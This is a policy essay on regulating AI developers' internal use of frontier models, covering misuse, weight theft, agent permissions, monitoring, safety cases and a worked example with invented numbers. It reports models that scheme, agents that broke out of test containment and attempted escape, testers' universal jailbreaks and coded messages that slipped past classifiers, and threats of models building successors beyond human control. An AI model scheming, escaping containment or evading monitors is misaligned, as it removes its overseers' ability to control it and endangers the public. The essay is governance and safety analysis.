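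Safety researchers need models that refuse less so they can measure dangerous abilities and build filters for the models customers use. If a legislature sets internal rules before anyone knows which work best, it could slow useful experiments without making anyone safer.

*Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023), from Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and civil society groups, partly supports this view. It asks more of developers when a model is more capable or more widely available. But its checklist for advanced models in closed development is still long, and includes red-teaming by independent experts, cybersecurity from the start of development, and a process for deciding when not to release a model.

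The argument that internal users are known and trusted supports looser requirements on misuse much better than looser requirements on misbehaving agents, because vetting users doesn't change how a model behaves.

### The case for equal rules

Kwon and Casper hold that a developer should take the same precautions with an internal system as it must take with a comparable released one, and should not escape them "simply because deployment occurs behind company walls". The hazard is the same, and the developer has usually built many of the safeguards already. Equal rules would also remove a reason to label a model "internal" while hundreds of people rely on it.

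The difficulty is deciding which systems are comparable. Kwon and Casper write that staff, unlike customers, may be able to rewrite the standing instructions that govern a model's behaviour, let it start training runs, or connect several models so that one decides which others to use. Connected models can behave in ways that none of them would alone. Two copies of one model are therefore not comparable if only one can change the company's training code. Rules written for the customer's copy might require tests of whether the model is suitable for children but not cover training code.

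Equal requirements could instead mean the same level of risk, with different safeguards. In a similar proposal, Delaney and colleagues want developers to write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe. For an internal model, the safety case would need to show that the model adds no meaningful risk compared with public AI and other tools.

That standard can change without anyone deciding to change it. If a rival releases a more dangerous model, the public baseline for risk rises, and every developer may then accept more risk internally. The standard works best for misuse, because a malicious employee gains little from an internal model if an equally helpful one is on sale. It works less well for sabotage, because no public model has access to the developer's training code.

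### The case for stricter rules

METR argued in January 2025 that developers should at least test a model for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use. It said they should also try to forecast what their next models will be able to do, and avoid building any that their safeguards can't handle. METR was concerned about malicious insiders and misaligned agents, and it also thought society probably would not want a few people to decide in secret how to use an extremely powerful model. Vetting internal users does little to prevent that if those few people run the company.

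Acharya and Delaney emphasise the risk of theft in *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*. Internal models may be well ahead of public ones in AI research, hacking and biotechnology, which makes them attractive targets for foreign governments. In July 2025 they judged that the industry's security was probably not good enough to stop such attackers. They recommend learning from nuclear and biological research, and they want the US government to test more internal systems and share intelligence with the companies.

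Stix and colleagues have the most detailed proposals, which focus on two threats. The first is that a company uses a model to build a better model, which then builds the next, until people can no longer follow or control the process. The second is that a small group gains so much economic or political power from internal models that it could overthrow a government. Outsiders might not notice either one until late.

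One proposal is for companies to extend their safety frameworks to internal use. Before staff start using a model, the company would test whether it schemes, meaning that it covertly pursues its own goals while appearing to work normally. The company would also test whether its controls could contain a scheming model. It would set tripwires in advance, specifying which worrying results would trigger which responses.

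A written usage policy would determine who may use each model and under what conditions. Access would depend on need and, for highly advanced models, possibly also on a security clearance. An Internal Deployment Team would handle the technical work, and an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board would make decisions independently. Separating them makes sense because engineers who have spent months preparing a model may not be the best people to decide whether it is ready. But the board will add little if its members lose money when a model is late.

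The remaining proposals involve outsiders. A company would prepare a system card before internal deployment and share it with cleared staff and relevant government agencies. It would also agree with governments on emergency plans that a serious incident report or a whistleblower could activate.

Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview and California's regular summaries are modest steps in this direction. Neither gives a government agency a full description of a model before staff start using it.

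The case for stricter internal requirements is weaker when an internal model has the same abilities, filters and permissions as a public one. Delaney and colleagues note that the period of internal use before release has shortened since GPT-4.

### An example with invented numbers

A simple calculation shows why the answer depends on the threat. All the numbers here are invented.

Suppose a model has 100 million public users, of whom one in a million is malicious and tries once a year to cause serious harm with its help. If safeguards stop 99 percent of those 100 attempts, one succeeds each year. The developer also has 3,000 staff who use the model without filters. If one in 10,000 of them is malicious and tries once a year, and nothing stops them, the expected number of successes is 0.3 a year, or about one every three years, so public use is the greater danger in this example.

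Suppose an agent misbehaves and causes harm once in every billion tasks. The public runs a billion tasks a year, and each harmful act does 1 unit of damage. Staff run only ten million tasks a year, but their agents have access to the company's most important systems, so each harmful act does 1,000 units of damage. Internal use is then more dangerous, with expected damage of 10 units a year compared with 1 unit from public use.

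| Threat | Public use | Internal use | After changing one input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse, successes per year | 100 million × 1/1,000,000 × 1% = 1 | 3,000 × 1/10,000 = 0.3 | If 1 in 1,000 staff is malicious, internal use gives 3 |
| Agents, damage per year | 1 billion × 1/1 billion × 1 = 1 | 10 million × 1/1 billion × 1,000 = 10 | If an internal act does 50 units of damage, internal use gives 0.5 |

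Changing one input reverses each ranking, and nobody knows the inputs' true values. A company that vets its staff well might have one malicious employee in 10,000 or one in 1,000, and it could not easily tell which. The calculation therefore doesn't support a general rule that internal use is safer or more dangerous than public use.

It is more useful for comparing safeguards. In the example, an employee without filters is 10,000 times as likely as a filtered member of the public to cause serious harm, and the total is low only because there are so few employees. If 30 testers keep the unfiltered version and the other 2,970 staff get the public's filters, the expected number of successes falls from 0.3 a year to about 0.006:

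30 × 1/10,000 + 2,970 × 1/10,000 × 1% = about 0.006

The company would remove 98 percent of the risk without changing its testers' work. The real benefit would probably be smaller, because a malicious employee might try to become a tester, and people who know how the filters work may be better at avoiding them.

A clean record can be weak evidence of safety. In the agent calculation, ten million tasks a year with a one-in-a-billion failure rate give an average of one harmful act per century. The developer could therefore go decades without an incident even though its internal agents posed ten times the public risk. The calculation treats each task as independent, but copies of a model can fail together, as OpenAI's agents did.

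### Safeguard by safeguard

If a safeguard mainly protects the user, the developer can relax it for internal users who understand the risk and can refuse to take it. If the safeguard protects other people, the developer can relax it only if something else protects them equally well. Safeguards should be stricter where internal use creates a danger that public use doesn't.

| Safeguard | Who is mainly harmed if it fails | Requirement inside the developer | Main reason |
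|---|---|---|---|
| Filters on disturbing content | The user | Looser | An informed user can accept the risk |
| Refusals and filters on dangerous help | Others | Equal; looser for approved tests | Some tests need unfiltered answers, but most work does not |
| User vetting and training | Others | Stricter | Staff may get weights or unfiltered versions |
| Access tiers | Others | Stricter | Each extra person with risky access adds to the danger |
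| Assessment before first use | Others, and sometimes the user | Equal for severe misuse, stricter for sabotage, looser for consumer problems | Harm can begin before release |
| Agent permissions | Others and the company | Stricter | The same failure can do more damage |
| Monitoring | Others and the company | Stricter | Agents can reach more, and outsiders can't see them |
| Security of the model | Others | Equal; stricter for a more capable model | A thief gains as much from an unreleased model as from a released one |
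| Incident reporting | Others | Stricter | No customers are there to notice a problem |
| Outside review | Others | Stricter | Reviewers need to see the company's systems as well as the model |

#### Filters, vetting and access tiers

The version that most staff use should refuse dangerous requests just as the public version does. Delaney and colleagues want developers to report whether their models reliably refuse clearly harmful instructions "even from authorized internal users", and how many employees and contractors can use versions with fewer filters. A company can keep refusals on by default and remove them only for a named tester running a particular test for a limited time.

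Delaney and colleagues divide access to a model into using it, training it further and getting its weights. An engineer may need to use a model every day but never need its weights. Delaney and colleagues include retired models that are still highly capable among those whose weights need protection, since a company could easily overlook them. For the most sensitive operations, they suggest requiring more than one person's approval, so that a dishonest or careless employee can't act alone.

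Vetting and training should be stricter for staff than for customers, most of whom get neither. A background check at hiring can't show whether a foreign government will later threaten an employee's family. Delaney and colleagues therefore ask whether staff learn to recognise manipulation and coercion, and whether they have a confidential way to report it. An employee who can report a threat without losing their job is less likely to give in to it.

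Access tiers should apply to senior staff too. A chief executive with no part in weapons testing does not need a model that helps design weapons. If executives can quietly exempt themselves, the tiers do little about the concentration of power that worries METR and Stix et al.

#### Assessment before staff use a model

Some tests consist of employees using a model, so a small group could try it first with restricted permissions. The company would finish testing for severe misuse and sabotage before giving everyone else access.

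Some tests can wait until the company prepares to release a model. Partnership on AI includes fairness among the things to test before release, but fairness matters less for a model that only fixes code. If the company wants the model to sort job applications, however, it should test for fairness first, because the applicants are third parties even if every user is an employee.

Internal models also change after the first assessment. Delaney and colleagues suggest a procedure for deciding when to reassess them. The developer first asks whether the system poses a higher risk than anything it has released, for example because it is more capable, has fewer safeguards, or comes from a new training method that makes misalignment harder to rule out, such as one that lets the model reason in a form people can't read. If so, the developer asks whether the old safety case still holds. If it doesn't,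 the developer has 14 days to update it. Otherwise it reports every three months, which should catch small changes that add up.

A 14-day deadline is shorter than Anthropic's 30 days, but it would still have been a third of the time that staff used Mythos Preview before its announcement. For a large increase in capability, the developer should finish the new safety case before wide use. The 14-day deadline is more suitable when new evidence about a model already in use undermines its existing safety case.

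#### Agent permissions and monitoring

*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026), a memorandum from Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network, proposes treating AI models with privileged access as possible insider threats. It is about government agencies and similar high-stakes users, but its argument applies at least as well to a developer. An organisation that limits what a new employee can open should not give an agent full access just because the engineer who started it has a senior account.

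The comparison with employees has limits, because an agent has no career to lose and a company may run thousands of copies that share the same flaw. But a company can also record everything an agent does and test it in staged situations, which it could hardly do to an employee. This lets the company widen an agent's permissions in stages, if its monitoring is good enough to show what happened at the previous stage.

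Charnock and colleagues give examples of internal uses that a developer might prohibit, such as letting a model put code into live products on its own, read customer data unsupervised, change its own weights or use the company's computing clusters. A complete ban on using the clusters would stop agents from running AI experiments, which is much of the reason for having the agents. A quota on computing power, with human approval for anything larger, would be more practical. The ban on unsupervised access to customer data is easier to defend, because customers did not agree to take part in an internal trial.

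Monitoring the developer's own agents also raises fewer privacy concerns than reading customers' conversations, which may cover their health or marriages. An internal coding agent mostly produces work that already belongs to the company. Employees still need some privacy, especially when asking a model how to report the company to a regulator. Monitoring could focus on agents' actions and on access to unfiltered versions of the model, without letting managers search employees' questions.

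#### Security

Keeping a model unreleased does not protect anyone if a thief copies its weights. METR points out that training is harder to undo than internal use or release. A company can switch off a product or tell staff to stop using a model, but the weights can be stolen for as long as they exist.

Kwon and Casper list protections that a highly capable internal model might need, including development computers isolated from the internet, hardware that stops people from copying the weights, and checks on the suppliers of the company's software and equipment. These measures are expensive and slow the company down, while competition rewards whoever uses the model first. A developer may therefore spend less on security than the danger to outsiders justifies.

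Protecting only one model's weights may also be too narrow. A paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, argues that regulation should often cover a developer's activities as a whole, including how it handles new algorithmic secrets. If an employee sells a training method that makes models much more capable, the buyer could use it to build a dangerous model without stealing one. A rule that applied only to particular models might miss this, but a rule for companies that spend above a certain amount on AI research could cover it.

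#### Reports and outside review

Inside a company, the threshold for recording a problem should be low. Delaney and colleagues want developers' reports to include any concerning behaviour during internal use, such as an agent that attempts something unauthorised and fails. They also think that severe misalignment in one company's model is evidence about other companies' models, because the likely causes are not specific to one company. OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records and find break-ins by its models, which shows that sharing such reports can be useful.

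Developers will report less if each report leads to a fine. Kwon and Casper suggest several penalties, including revenue-based fines and personal liability for executives who knowingly misrepresent internal systems. Such penalties make sense for hiding an incident or lying about it. A company that promptly reports an agent's failed attempt to escape should not face them, because that would give it a reason not to look for such attempts.

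*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* explains that outside reviewers of internal use need direct access to the company's permissions and monitoring. Delaney and colleagues also want each risk report to contain the strongest arguments against its conclusions. This would help reviewers find weak points, though a company may miss its own most serious mistake.

### Contractors and staff with no need for access

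An employment contract is a poor basis for deciding who gets a riskier model. At the invented rate of one malicious person in 10,000, a group of 50,000 contractors using a model without filters would include about five malicious people, compared with an expected 0.3 among the 3,000 employees in the example. Giving access to thousands more people through outside firms adds risk even if they are as trustworthy as the company's own staff.

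A contractor who rates ordinary answers should get a filtered model and an account that can do little besides rate them. One hired to look for dangerous answers needs the same vetting, containment and logging as an employee who does that work. The company itself should check the vetting, since it grants the access.

Contractors also need protection as users, because they see some unpleasant material. Partnership on AI calls on developers to make sure that people who label data earn more than the local living wage, get clear instructions, can opt out of tasks and have an effective way to report problems.

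Most of a developer's staff don't need a helpful-only model either. An accountant could reasonably use the newest model to check invoices, with the same filters as the public and access only to the relevant files. If that model has no public version yet, the company could use the safeguards it intends to sell it with, or those of its latest product.

### Outside testers and early customers

Outside testers sometimes need more access than most employees. Anthropic and OpenAI gave government testers in Britain and the United States non-public versions of their classifiers, according to Charnock and colleagues. The testers found "universal jailbreaks", tricks that work for many different requests, and coded messages that got past the safeguards. The companies used these findings to strengthen the safeguards. Testers limited to the public version might have missed some of the weaknesses.

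Refusals and filters can therefore be looser for a qualified tester, whoever employs them, but containment can't be. The break-ins that Anthropic found in its records all began in exercises that an outside company had built, and Anthropic and that company could each have assumed that the other had checked the network connection. The developer should make one named person responsible for that check before the test starts.

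Customers with early access are in a different position because they use the model for their own work on their own systems. Anthropic's partners used Mythos Preview to find security flaws before attackers did, which may have protected many people. Partnership on AI recommends trying a model in limited, experimental settings before a full release.

Once a customer with early access to an unreleased model connects an agent to its own systems, the developer can't see or restrict that agent as easily as an internal one. The customer's clients may not know that an unreleased model is handling their data. Early access exposes them to the model just as a release would, so they should have at least the same protection. The developer can remove a filter that would block the customer's defensive work, but should require strict permissions, a quick way to stop the agent, and prompt reporting of anything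 that goes wrong.

### A model the developer never releases

If a model never leaves the company, internal events such as wide access or new permissions have to trigger assessments and reports. A model like Anthropic's Model 2 would then need a full assessment even though it was not being released to customers.

Such models could become more common. Delaney and colleagues warn that developers may become reluctant to sell models that greatly speed up AI research, because their competitors would benefit. The gap between what companies have and what the public knows about would then grow.

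*Beware delaying public deployment*, a 2026 essay, tentatively recommends against postponing a release unless the developer also slows down development and internal use. It raises the concern that well-meant delays are widening the gap between internal and public access. Releasing a model lets outsiders study it and shows the public what AI can do. But releasing a model that finds flaws in major operating systems also gives attackers a tool before everyone has had time to fix those flaws.

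A developer can delay release for good reasons and still act on the essay's concern. If it decides that a model is too dangerous for customers, it should review the model's internal permissions at the same time. Careful internal use could continue if the danger is anonymous misuse, but it makes little sense to let the model keep its access to training code if the danger is that it might evade control.

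Requirements are harder to enforce when there is no release for regulators to block. One of Kwon and Casper's proposals is to restrict a company's external deployment until it shows that its internal use complies. For a model that the company doesn't plan to sell, this would work only if the restriction covered the company's other products. That would be a severe penalty, so regulators should probably reserve it for serious or repeated breaches.

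### Would strict internal rules hinder safety research?

A badly designed rule for containing dangerous models could stop researchers from studying them. For example, if a company had to keep refusals on in every internal copy of a model, its testers could not find out what a thief might do with it after training the refusals away.

The stricter requirements in the table mostly don't restrict the research itself. A researcher who uses an isolated machine to ask a helpful-only model about viruses doesn't need to give the model access to the company's training code. Logging the session and getting a colleague's approval take some time, but they don't change the experiment.

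Companies may also be able to keep fewer unfiltered (helpful-only) models. One commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, a post about how a small group could use AI to seize power, thinks it plausible that companies could train useful internal models without making them helpful-only. For a particular test, they could train a copy to stop refusing and delete its weights afterwards. The extra training would take time and might change the copy in other ways that made the test less informative. For occasional tests, this could still be better than keeping a helpful-only model permanently available.

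Waiting for permission is a more serious problem. If a regulator took up to 90 days to approve each experiment, as the EU allows for high-risk laboratory work, it would delay safety research along with everything else. The regulator could instead approve a type of work once, then let the developer begin further experiments of that type after giving notice. The EU already does this for work with low-risk organisms on approved premises.

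Paperwork could also take researchers away from research, particularly as the people who understand a model best would have to help write its safety case. Delaney and colleagues try to limit this by letting companies reuse recent tests that are still valid and asking for only a short update when the risk has barely changed. The burden would then be greatest after a large increase in capability, when the research is also most needed. Developers might have to hire more people to handle the paperwork.

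A careful developer may also fall behind a careless one. Kwon and Casper describe how the first company to use a very capable model internally can gain an advantage that keeps growing. This is a good reason to apply the same rules to all leading developers, though the problem will remain where some of them are outside a regulator's reach. But weak internal safeguards can also cause delays, as when OpenAI paused some of its training to improve security.
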